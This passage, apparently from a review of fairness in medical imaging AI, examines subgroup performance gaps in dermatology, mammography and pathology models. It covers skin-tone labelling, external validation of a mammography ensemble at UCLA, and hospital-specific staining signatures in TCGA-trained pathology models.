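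However, the skin-tone gaps may be mostly noise. A difference between the best and worst group is always positive, as Lotfinia and colleagues showed for X-rays. With an average of about 17 cancers per group in the DDI test images, random error alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.11. The worst group also differed between networks. It was the lightest skin for the network trained on cancer images and the darkest for DINOv3.

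### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

All these comparisons by skin tone depend on the Fitzpatrick scale or something close to it. The scale dates from 1975 and describes how easily skin burns or tans in ultraviolet light. Alluhaibi notes that it was not designed as a general scale of skin colour, and that researchers have questioned whether it is valid and repeatable for fairness tests. Two people with the same skin colour can burn differently, and one type can cover a wide range of colours.

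The scale also gives each patient a single type, although skin colour varies over the body. The palms and soles of a person with dark skin are much lighter than the forearms, so a photograph labelled type VI can show pale skin. When staff assign the type from a photograph, lighting and the camera's colour settings affect their judgment. The Stanford team reduced this problem by using notes from clinic visits. In the Google study, clinicians estimated the type or staff judged it later from the images, and the type remained unknown for 536 cases.

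Errors in skin-tone labels usually make a performance gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model catches 70% of cancers on light skin and 50% on dark skin, and 15% of the patients in each labeled group belong in the other. The measured sensitivity would be 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% = 67% for the light group and 53% for the dark group. The 20-point gap would appear as 14 points, and a small study would be less likely to detect it.

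Because few images show skin of type I or type VI, most studies merge the six types into three groups, and some into two. A model that works on type V but fails on type VI could then have acceptable average performance for the merged group, particularly if most of the group's patients are type V.

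## A mammography model tested at a Los Angeles health system

Screening mammography uses X-rays to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each examination and recalls the woman for more tests if anything looks suspicious. In *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) tested a model for reading mammograms on women screened at the University of California, Los Angeles health system (UCLA Health). The model had already done well at an outside hospital in Sweden.

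### How the ensemble was built

The model came from the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, an open competition that began in 2016. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports that 126 teams from 44 countries took part. Each team wrote a program to estimate a woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months of her mammogram. Kaiser Permanente Washington, in Washington state, supplied 144,231 examinations, and the organisers kept 30% of this data for the held-out test. The images stayed on a secure server, where the teams could train their programs on them but not view them.

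The organisers then combined the best models into an ensemble, using logistic regression:

log-odds of cancer = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + c·R

Each s is one model's score for the examination, between 0 and 1, and the weights come from the Kaiser training data. One version of the ensemble uses only the models' scores. The combined version adds R, which is 1 if the radiologist recalled the woman and 0 if not, and has its own weights. Schaffter and colleagues describe eight methods as inputs, while Hsu and colleagues count 11 models from six teams.

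Some of the ensemble's training images came from outside Kaiser. The winning team first trained its network on outside images with the tumours marked, then refined it on the Kaiser images. Ribli, Horváth and colleagues (2018) trained another of the top models only on a public archive and images from a university in Budapest (*Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*).

### How the Los Angeles patients differed

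| | Kaiser (source) | Karolinska, Stockholm | UCLA (local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 144,231 | 166,578 | 121,753 |
| Women | 85,580 | 68,008 | 41,343 |
| Mean age | 58.4 | 53.3 | 58.9 |
| Women with cancer within 12 months | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Race and ethnicity | Mostly White | Mostly White | 58.3% White, 10.8% Hispanic, 10.3% Asian, 9.0% Black, 11.6% other |

The women at Kaiser and UCLA were close in age. Cancer rates per examination were also similar, about 0.6% at UCLA and 0.7% at Kaiser. The rate per woman was higher at UCLA only because each woman there had more examinations (2.9 on average, against 1.7 at Kaiser).

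About 6% of the UCLA examinations with a recorded history were of women who had already had breast cancer. Hsu and colleagues note that teams developed most of the challenge models on public datasets that usually exclude such women.

### Results with and without the radiologist

The table compares specificity when each version's threshold is set to catch the same share of cancers as the radiologists did. For Stockholm, where two radiologists read each mammogram, it uses the first reader. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

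| | Kaiser, held-out test | Karolinska | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ensemble alone | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.852 (0.836–0.869) |
| AUROC, ensemble with radiologist | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.935 (0.923–0.945) |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 85.9% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Specificity, ensemble alone | 76.1% | 92.5% | 69.7% (63.7–74.9%) |
| Specificity, ensemble with radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% (91.6–93.4%) |

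The ensemble alone had an AUROC 0.043 lower at UCLA than at Kaiser. To catch as many cancers as the UCLA radiologists, it would have recalled 303 of every 1,000 women without cancer, while the radiologists recalled 70. At a stricter threshold that matched the radiologists' specificity, it caught only 54.7% of cancers (50.8–58.8%). None of the individual models had an AUROC above 0.828 at UCLA.

The Swedish test did not reveal this problem, because the ensemble did better there than at Kaiser. Schaffter and colleagues suggest that cancers are easier to detect in Sweden because more time passes between screenings.

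Combining the model with the radiologist's decision nearly hides the model's loss, since the combined AUROC fell by only 0.007. But most of the combined AUROC comes from the radiologist's decision. For a yes-or-no reader, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, because ties count as half, so the UCLA radiologists alone score (0.826 + 0.930)/2 = 0.878.

The ensemble raised this to 0.935, partly by ranking women to whom the radiologist gave the same answer. This ranking did not improve recall decisions. At the radiologists' specificity, the combined version caught 81.3% of cancers, compared with 82.6% for the radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. At Kaiser, it had cut false alarms from 95 to 80 per 1,000 women without cancer.

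### Results by patient group at UCLA

Hsu and colleagues broke down the combined version's results by race and ethnicity, age, body mass index, breast density, cancer type and history of breast cancer. This breakdown does not show how the ensemble alone performed in each group. Schaffter and colleagues did not report results by race, so readers cannot calculate a performance gap for each racial group from the two papers. The comparison is instead with the radiologists who read the same mammograms.

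| Group | Measure | Ensemble with radiologist | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier breast cancer | Sensitivity | 59.6% (46.6–71.7%) | 85.0% |
| Earlier breast cancer | Specificity | 80.3% (73.4–86.1%) | 94.5% (93.6–95.4%) |
| Hispanic women | Specificity | 89.4% (87.3–91.0%) | 92.6% (91.9–93.3%) |
| Dense breasts | Sensitivity | 68.0% (58.9–76.5%) | 68.5% (60.2–76.8%) |
| Non-dense breasts | Sensitivity | 85.3% (80.8–89.5%) | 85.7% (81.1–90.0%) |

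The table omits the interval for the radiologists' sensitivity in women with earlier breast cancer because the paper gives it as 46.6–71.7%. That range does not contain the sensitivity of 85.0% and is the same as the interval for the combined version.

Women who had already had breast cancer fared worst. Among them, the combined version missed 25 more of every 100 cancers than the radiologists did and raised 142 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The ensemble's scores must often have outweighed the radiologists' correct decisions. Hsu and colleagues suggest that scars from earlier surgery look like cancer on a mammogram, which would explain the false alarms more easily than the missed cancers.

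Among Hispanic women without cancer, the model gave 32 more false alarms per 1,000 than the radiologists did. Its sensitivity for this group did not differ significantly from the radiologists', but if Hispanic women had cancer as often as other women, the test included only about 60 of their cancers. That would give the sensitivity estimate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

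AUROC was similar across racial and ethnic groups, so the gap for Hispanic women may be partly a threshold effect. Sensitivity was lower for Asian women than for other women, but this was also true of the radiologists. The combined version did not differ significantly from the radiologists in any other racial group, or by age or body mass index.

Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which can hide a tumour on an X-ray. The combined version's AUROC was 0.87 (0.83–0.90) for dense breasts and 0.95 (0.93–0.96) for non-dense breasts. The radiologists' sensitivity fell just as much for dense breasts, which suggests that the image is the main problem. Both the radiologists and the combined version were better at detecting ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, than invasive cancer.

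### Gaps that do not need a faulty model

Some features of the UCLA test could create or distort a subgroup gap even if the model treated every group alike.

Hsu and colleagues analysed 37,317 of the 121,753 examinations. The subset included 78% of the cancers that radiologists had caught but only 30% of the examinations they had correctly cleared. Each examination was weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a correctly cleared examination counts 3.4 times and a caught cancer 1.3 times. Without the weights, the radiologists' specificity in the subset would be 90.5% instead of 93.0%. Selection depended on the outcome and not on race, so the weighting should not create a racial gap, although it widens the margins of error.

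A greater concern is that the researchers excluded examinations with missing images or clinical data before sampling. Whether a woman had a history of breast cancer was recorded for 50% of the full cohort but 82% of the analysed subset. If complete records are more common in some groups, or among healthier women within a group, the measured gaps could be too large or too small.

All the UCLA machines came from Hologic, and the Kaiser and Swedish hospitals used similar equipment, so a change of manufacturer probably does not explain the overall drop in performance. But results can also differ between machines from the same maker. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system in the British screening programme. It recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9%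 of those on a newer one. If Hispanic women in Los Angeles more often attended clinics with newer machines, they could have more false alarms for reasons unrelated to ethnicity.

Results on one manufacturer's mammography machines also may not hold on another's. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found that an algorithm did much worse on Philips machines than on Siemens and GE ones, even with a separate threshold for each manufacturer.

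The UCLA labels apply to the whole examination. They record whether a woman was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months, but not where the tumour was. A model is therefore scored as correct if it flags the right woman for the wrong spot, and as wrong if it misses a tumour that was not yet visible. If one group has more fast-growing cancers, the model's sensitivity will be lower for that group even if it reads every image equally well. The Google system flagged 25.0% of cancers that appeared between screenings, but found the exact lesion in only 58.1% of those.

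The labels also favour the radiologists, because their recalls lead to diagnoses. Of the 723 cancers in the full cohort, 597 were diagnosed after a recall. If only the model flagged a cancer and it went undiagnosed for a year, the flag counts as a false alarm.

The cancer outcomes come from a registry that covers hospitals across Southern California. If a woman moved away and was then diagnosed elsewhere, the data wrongly list her as healthy, and a correct flag counts as a false alarm. Groups that move more often would therefore appear to have more false alarms. However, this effect is too small to explain the Hispanic gap of 32 false alarms per 1,000 examinations. The registry found about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Even if it had missed another 6 per 1,000 among Hispanic women, and the model had flagged all of them, this would add only about 6 false alarms per 1,000.

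The Hispanic gap could be due to chance. Hsu and colleagues made at least 28 comparisons between the combined version and the radiologists, and the P-value for this one was 0.004. If the comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, the probability of at least one P-value that low would be about 11%. The gap for women with earlier breast cancer is much larger and appears in both measures, so neither chance nor the labels can easily explain all of it.

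### Two subgroup studies at Emory

The Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) comes from four Emory University hospitals in Georgia and includes nearly equal numbers of Black and White women. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on part of EMBED to distinguish normal mammogram patches from those a radiologist had marked as suspicious. They tested it on held-out patches from the same dataset, only 1.3% of which showed a confirmed cancer.

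The AUROC was 0.972 for White patients, 0.976 for Black patients and 0.978 for others. Woo and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of race, age, breast density and type of finding. The odds of a false alarm were 2.4 times as high in moderately dense breasts as in the fattiest (1.8–3.2) and 3.9 times as high in the densest (2.5–6.0). Race and age had no significant effect on false alarms.

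The odds of missing a marked patch were 0.88 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (0.71–1.09), a difference that could be due to chance. The network most often missed architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without a visible lump. It missed 19% of those patches, compared with 7% of patches overall.

Before the regression, nearly every group difference had a P-value below 0.001. Woo and colleagues attribute the change after regression to confounding, but the original P-values were also unreliable because they came from t-tests on 200 random resamples of the same test set. This method overstates the evidence, as Yang and colleagues' resampling did.

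Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested Lunit INSIGHT DBT on 163,449 Emory examinations. Tomosynthesis is a three-dimensional form of mammography. About 85% of the patients in the product's training data were White and 4% were Black, while 46% of the Emory examinations were of Black women. Lunit partly funded the study, and several Lunit employees are co-authors.

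The model's overall AUROC was 0.91, close to the 0.93 in the company's submission to the US Food and Drug Administration. Sensitivity was lower, at 73% compared with 86%, and so was the false positive rate, at 7% compared with 16%.

| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.92 (0.91–0.94) | 77% (73–80%) | 7% |
| Black | 0.91 (0.89–0.92) | 71% (67–74%) | 7% |
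| Asian | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 69% (57–81%) | 8% |
| Hispanic | 0.87 (0.78–0.95) | 70% (52–87%) | 7% |
| Under 50 | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | 71% (64–77%) | 5% |
| 75 and over | 0.91 (0.89–0.94) | 81% (76–87%) | 12% |
| Fattiest breasts | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 73% (64–82%) | 5% |
| Densest breasts | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | 62% (49–76%) | 7% |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the product's performance did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity or age. It missed about 6 more of every 100 cancers in Black women than in White women, and a simple test of those two proportions gives a P-value of about 0.01, before correction for the number of groups. Differences in the types of cancer the two groups had could explain this gap, since the product caught 83% of invasive cancers but only 55% of non-invasive ones. The false positive rate was also more than twice as high in women aged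 75 and over as in women under 50, a much larger gap than chance would be likely to produce.

### Newer commercial systems

Newer products show some of the pattern seen at UCLA. They usually perform worse on dense breasts, and their false alarm rates vary with age. Large racial gaps are rare, but most studies could not have detected a moderate one.

*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software from DeepHealth, which had also entered the DREAM challenge, at 109 clinics in four US states. The study compared 370,692 examinations from before the clinics began using the software with 208,891 from after. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist, and a second specialist reviewed examinations that the software scored as high-risk but the radiologist had cleared. The last column divides the rise in recalls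 by the rise in cancers found.

| Group | Cancers found per 1,000, before and after | Women recalled per 1,000, before and after | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.65 → 6.88 | 96 → 100 | 4 |
| Black | 4.47 → 5.38 | 105 → 111 | 6 |
| Hispanic | 3.36 → 4.09 | 108 → 118 | 14 |
| Non-dense breasts | 4.21 → 5.10 | 79 → 84 | 6 |
| Dense breasts | 5.04 → 6.18 | 137 → 146 | 8 |

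Cancer detection rose by 20% to 23% in every group, which Louis and colleagues, most of whom work for DeepHealth, describe as an equitable benefit. Recalls rose most among Hispanic women, similar to the pattern of false alarms at UCLA, though the differences between racial groups were not significant after adjustment. Because the study compared results before and after the software was introduced, other changes at the clinics may have affected the results. The study also had too little follow-up to count missed cancers, so it does not show whether the software misses more of them in one group.

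British studies found no consistent gap by ethnicity. Kelly and colleagues tested the Google system on 115,973 women, with 39 months of follow-up. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are low because they include cancers that appeared years later. The system did worst in women of mixed ethnicity, where its sensitivity was 4.8 points below the radiologist's. That group had 21 cancers, so the system detected one fewer than the radiologist. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a test needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group to detect a difference of five points.

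Few studies reach that number. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) had fewer than 300 cancers in 25 of its 29 subgroups. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije and colleagues, 2025) used 306,839 British mammograms to simulate replacing the second of two human readers with software. The results were at least as good as human double reading for every age, density and ethnic group. Both studies measured a human and a model together, so the human reader may have hidden some of the model's weaknesses, as with the combined version at UCLA.

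Age has a clearer effect. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) found that three systems all performed better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. An earlier study, covered in AJMC's *Patient characteristics affect AI performance in breast cancer screening*, tested an approved tomosynthesis product on cancer-free examinations from four racial and ethnic groups and found that patient characteristics strongly affected the scores.

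Newer evidence for women who have already had breast cancer is more encouraging but limited. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) examined 24,427 mammograms scored by a product called Transpara. When scores of intermediate risk or higher counted as positive, sensitivity was 90.5% (71.1–97.3%) in women with earlier breast surgery and 92.1% (86.9–95.3%) in women with no surgery or biopsy clip. The figure for women with earlier surgery is probably based on only 21 cancers, so the study could have missed a gap of 15 percentage points.

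*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) looked at 454 breast cancer survivors who later developed cancer in the other breast. Software caught 59.7% of these cancers from the mammogram alone, compared with 53.5% for radiologists. These results do not test Hsu and colleagues' explanation, because the scars from cancer surgery are in the treated breast.

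## Cancer pathology models trained on public tissue archives

Doctors confirm most cancers by examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. Laboratory staff freeze the tissue, or fix it in formalin and set it in wax, then cut a slice, mount it on glass and stain it with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner photographs the slide as thousands of small tiles, usually at 20 or 40 times magnification, and joins them into a whole-slide image. One such image at 20 times magnification takes up 1 to 2 gigabytes (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*).

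A digital slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once. Developers cut the image into tiles and run each tile through a pretrained encoder. A smaller network, trained on slides with a known answer, then combines the features of all the tiles into one prediction for the slide.

Many of the training slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US government programme that collected tumours from hundreds of hospitals and other suppliers to study their genes. It holds more than 20,000 digital slides of 24 tumour types, with clinical and genetic data on the patients. Because the contributors differ in both their laboratories and their patients, a model trained on TCGA has many possible shortcuts to learn and may perform poorly at a new hospital, despite the large number of contributors.

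### Who is in the archives

*Analysis of Racial/Ethnic Representation in Select Basic and Applied Cancer Research Studies* counted 12,980 people in TCGA and TARGET, a similar programme for childhood cancers. Of these, 73.3% were White, 8.9% African American and 5.6% Asian, and 11.6% had no recorded race. Among people with a recorded race, about 83% were White and 10% African American. *Tackling the lack of diversity in cancer research* reports that more than 80% of TCGA samples are of European ancestry.

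The racial mix varies by cancer. *Characteristics of The Cancer Genome Atlas cases relative to U.S. general population* compared TCGA with US cancer registries and found a different mix for 13 of 18 cancer types. Black patients were under-represented in eight of them: cancers of the cervix, oesophagus, liver, ovary, pancreas, prostate, soft tissue and stomach. Patients in the "Other" category (Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native) were over-represented in eight. *Unveiling Disparities* reports that 42.7% of the 377 patients in the liver cancer set were Asian and 4.5% (17 people) were non-Hispanic Black.

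*MicroRNAs and Cancer Racial Disparities* found only five TCGA cancer types with more than 50 non-Hispanic Black patients, and none with more than 50 Hispanic patients. Samples this small limit what researchers can learn or test. If a model is right for 80% of 50 patients, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA) is a comparable collection of medical scans from cancer patients. Dulaney and Virostko (2024) compared it with the US cancer population in *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*. The table gives relative differences, so if Black patients made up 12% of US cancer patients, a figure of −35.8% would mean that they made up 7.7% of the archive.

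| Group, compared with US cancer patients | All cancers | Breast | Lung | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +5.3% | −3.3% | +7.8% | −2.0% |
| Black | −35.8% | +31.3% | −58.7% | −38.0% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | +3.8% | −20.2% | +5.6% | +150% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | −47.7% | −51.6% | −44.6% | −77.4% |
| Hispanic | −14.7% | −38.5% | −27.3% | −33.0% |

One lung screening trial supplied 93% of the lung patients, so a single study can determine the patient mix. Only 54 of the 179 human studies reported patients' race, and the skin and blood cancer studies that did had no Black patients.

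### How a slide reveals its hospital

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide, using slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients across six cancer types. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for a kidney cancer. Networks can also identify the hospital from an X-ray about as reliably.

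Slides from different sites could differ because of differences in patients or laboratories. A network given only the patients' clinical details, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, identified the site with an average AUROC of 0.623, so patient differences probably explain little of the result. To test the laboratory explanation, Howard and colleagues took breast cancer slides from one hospital and slightly altered the colours of 23 of them. A network then identified those 23 perfectly.

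Laboratories often use stain normalisation, which adjusts colours so that slides from different places look alike. Models could still identify a slide's site after normalisation, with an AUROC above 0.85 in all six cancers for every method that Howard and colleagues tried, including conversion to greyscale. Normalisation corrects average colour but has little effect on fine texture, which also differed between sites.

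### Preserved-site validation

Researchers who have only one dataset usually test a model by cross-validation. They divide the patients into several equal parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the last, and repeat until each fold has served as the test. If they divide patients at random, most hospitals end up in both training and test data, so a model can score well by recognising hospitals. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site validation, which keeps each hospital in a single fold:

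1. For each hospital, count the patients with and without the feature to be predicted, such as a gene mutation.
2. Assign every hospital to exactly one of k folds. Howard and colleagues used three.
3. Of all possible assignments, choose the one in which the folds are most alike.
4. Train on k − 1 folds, test on the remaining one, and repeat k times.
5. Compare the average AUROC with the result of ordinary cross-validation. The difference estimates how much of the ordinary result depended on seeing the same hospitals in training.

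Step 3 minimises the total squared difference between each fold's counts and a perfectly even split:

error = Σ over folds c and classes f of (Σₛ mₛ,c · nₛ,f − Nf/k)²

Here mₛ,c is 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 otherwise, nₛ,f is the number of hospital s's patients in class f, and Nf is the total number of patients in class f. Suppose researchers want to divide four hospitals into two folds. Each hospital has 100 patients, of whom 40, 10, 30 and 20 have a mutation. An even split would put 50 patients with the mutation and 150 without it in each fold. Pairing the first hospital with the second achieves this, so the error is 0. Pairing the first with the third puts 70 patients with the mutation and 130 without it in one fold, and 30 with it and 170 without it in the other. Each of the four counts is off by 20, so the error is 4 × 20² = 1,600.

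The method produced a perfectly even split for 32 of the 58 features that Howard and colleagues studied. For seven features, all in colorectal cancer, the folds were badly uneven because few sites had contributed data.

Across the 58 features, AUROC was on average 0.069 lower with preserved-site validation. Of the 56 features that models could predict under ordinary cross-validation, they could no longer predict 20 (36%) better than chance. Stain normalisation or random colour changes during training reduced that share to between 17% and 27%. The table gives some of the larger drops.

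| Feature | Cancer | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, preserved-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous cell lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA gene mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous cell lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| No progression within three years | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
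| Mucinous (mucus-producing) tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions of features that pathologists can see held up much better. Models distinguished the two main types of breast cancer, ductal and lobular, almost as well at unseen hospitals. Some genetic predictions also held up, including TP53 mutations in breast cancer. Results for rare mutations are less certain because, with few cases, they can change by chance.

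### How a hospital can stand in for ancestry

Hospitals serve different populations, so the submitting site is a good predictor of a patient's ancestry. Suppose one hospital in an archive has 85 patients of African ancestry and 15 of European ancestry, and the other hospitals together have 45 and 855. A model that only recognises the first hospital's staining, and scores all of its slides above the others, would correctly rank 64.3% of pairs made up of one patient of each ancestry. Another 35.1% would be ties, which count as half, giving an AUROC for ancestry of 0.643 + 0.176 = 0.82. This is close to the 0.798 that Howard and colleagues found in breast cancer, although the model has learned nothing about tumours. If the first hospital is kept out of training, the model loses this advantage because it cannot learn to associate that hospital's staining with African ancestry.

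In the breast cancer data, the University of Chicago was the only site where most patients had African ancestry (17 of 20). Of the tiles from that site that the model attributed to African ancestry, more came from patients of European ancestry with ordinary cross-validation than with preserved-site validation. This fits the explanation, but the test included only three patients of European ancestry.

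Breast tissue could still contain signs of ancestry despite the AUROC of 0.507. Excluding the one hospital with many patients of African ancestry from training removes many of the examples a model could learn from, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide a real association that exists at only one site. They suggest studying slides from a single laboratory.

In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how well self-reported race could be predicted from pathology slides. They used 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai in New York, which stains and scans its routine slides centrally. Of the patients with a recorded race, 36,388 (17.5%) were Black. The AUROC averaged 0.662 across 25 organs and was 0.793 for skin and 0.750 for breast. Comparing only breast patients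 with similar diagnoses lowered the breast AUROC to 0.743.

Slides therefore contain some information about race even without differences between laboratories, though usually only a modest amount. It may come from the tissue itself, such as pigment in the skin, or from differences in which patients have a biopsy and where on the body. As with X-rays, showing that a network can predict race from a slide does not show that a cancer model uses that information.

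### Newer encoders and old signatures

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* notes that regulators in the United States and the European Union have approved more than 100 tools that predict a result directly from a whole slide. Most new models of this kind use foundation models, which are large encoders that developers pretrain, usually without labels and sometimes on a billion or more image tiles. Tests suggest that many of these encoders do not ignore differences in staining, although they could learn to.

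Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, tested three encoders, UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow. Simple classifiers trained on the encoders' features correctly identified which of 12 hospitals a lung tile came from 52% to 72% of the time. Stain normalisation reduced accuracy, but the classifiers could still often identify the hospital. For breast tiles from 13 hospitals, accuracy with UNI fell from 67% to 50%.

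The researchers then trained cancer models on these features and tested them in two ways. The first test used hospitals absent from training. In the second, each training hospital supplied only one diagnosis, and the test reversed the pairing of hospitals and diagnoses, so a model that had learned to recognise hospitals would give wrong answers. The table gives accuracy with UNI.

| Task | Same hospitals in training and test | New hospitals | Pairing reversed |
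|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 95% | 93% | 80% |
| Kidney cancer type | 95% | 87% | 69% |
| Sarcoma type | 96% | 87% | 22% |
| TP53 mutation, lung | 69% | 50% | 29% |
| IDH1 mutation, brain | 92% | 76% | 29% |

The last column is an extreme case, but it shows that models often based their predictions on the hospital when it conflicted with the tissue. The column for new hospitals is more realistic. There, performance hardly dropped for lung cancer type but dropped much more for the mutation predictions. The drop for IDH1 was 5 percentage points with the Prov-GigaPath encoder and 31 with Virchow.

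Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides in steps, from none to complete, and always tested on slides without the link. They used six encoders on four tasks, each with slides from two hospitals. Accuracy consistently fell as the link grew stronger. Averaged over all steps, balanced accuracy for breast cancer type was 89% with CONCH and 86% with KEEP, two encoders trained on images paired with text, but 62% to 67% with the four trained on images alone. These figures are for the simpler of two ways of combining tiles.

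Lin and colleagues also found CONCH more robust, perhaps because text descriptions direct an encoder towards what pathologists look for. But training with text does not guarantee robustness. KEEP, which was also trained with text, had the lowest average accuracy of the six models on lymph node slides, at 55%. Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical method for removing differences between hospitals from the features. It lowered average accuracy in 34 of 48 comparisons and raised it in 14.

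### Race gaps in tests on Boston patients

Neither study of encoders reported results by race, but *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (Vaidya, Chen and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2024) did. According to Mass General Brigham's press release on the study, *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, the researchers built models from TCGA and the EBRAINS brain tumour atlas, both of which consist mainly of White patients. They tested the models on slides from more than 4,300 patients at Mass General Brigham, in Boston, and in TCGA.

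The models were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients in all three tasks:

| Task | Gap between White and Black patients |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing types of breast cancer | 3.7% |
| Distinguishing types of lung cancer | 10.9% |
| Predicting IDH1 mutation in glioma, a brain tumour | 16% |

The release describes these as gaps in correct classifications. It gives no margins of error and notes that some groups were small. It also does not separate the Boston and TCGA results, so the figures do not show whether the gap between races widened at the new hospital.

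Standard corrections, such as reweighting, reduced the gaps only slightly. Replacing the encoder with a foundation model reduced them more but did not eliminate them. Some of that improvement could depend on where the encoder's pretraining slides came from. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* warns that tests can overstate performance when they use images from the institutions that supplied an encoder's training data.

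### Fairness training

A Harvard group led by Kun-Hsing Yu tested four models for demographic performance gaps across 20 cancer types and published the results in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025. All four had gaps by race, gender or age, in about 29% of diagnostic tasks, according to Caruso's Harvard Medical School article *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*. For example, the models had trouble telling lung cancer types apart in African American and male patients, and breast cancer types in younger patients. Gaps in some of the other tasks could have gone undetected because the groups were small.

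The group's remedy, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which trains the model to produce similar features for slides with the same cancer type, even when the patients come from different demographic groups, and different features for different cancer types. This resembles matching features within each diagnosis, which Parikh and colleagues tested on chest X-rays. FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by about 88%.

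A reduction that large on one set of slides might not carry over to another hospital, as studies of corrected chest X-ray models have shown. Yu's group is now working with institutions in other countries to look for bias where patients and laboratory practices differ.

In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), a network that accounts for its own uncertainty had a smaller accuracy gap between racial groups than an ordinary network. The gap was 38.1% smaller on TCGA, the source data, and 78.3% smaller on CPTAC, a separate collection of tumours. The improvement on outside data is encouraging, but these percentages are relative, and a large reduction in a small gap may amount to only a few patients.

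### Three explanations for the gaps

The simplest explanation is that the models were trained on too few Black patients. The makeup of the archives fits this, and so does the improvement with foundation models, which are trained on far more tissue. The failure of reweighting is weak evidence against it, because counting the same patient's slide ten times adds no new kinds of tumour to the training data. But Yu's group also found gaps where the demographic groups had similar numbers of samples, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation.

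Site signatures more easily explain why a model loses accuracy at a new hospital than why it loses more accuracy for Black patients there. If one laboratory prepares everyone's slides, the staining is the same for Black and White patients. Site signatures could still contribute indirectly if, for example, most Black patients with squamous lung cancer in the archive came from one hospital. A model could then classify them by that hospital's staining, learn little about their tumours, and do badly on similar patients elsewhere.

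Site signatures are a more plausible cause of the race gap for IDH1 mutation than for lung cancer type. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, accuracy at new hospitals fell by 5 to 31 points for IDH1 mutation but by only 1 to 3 points for lung cancer type. The lung cancer drop is much smaller than the 10.9% race gap that Vaidya's team found for that task. This comparison is indirect, since the two studies used different encoders and patients.

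The third possibility is that the tumours themselves differ between groups. Howard and colleagues cite evidence that African American women more often have high-grade breast tumours and triple-negative ones, which lack the three receptors that common drugs target. Yu's group suggests that models also use mutations as a clue to cancer type, and do worse in groups where those mutations are rarer.

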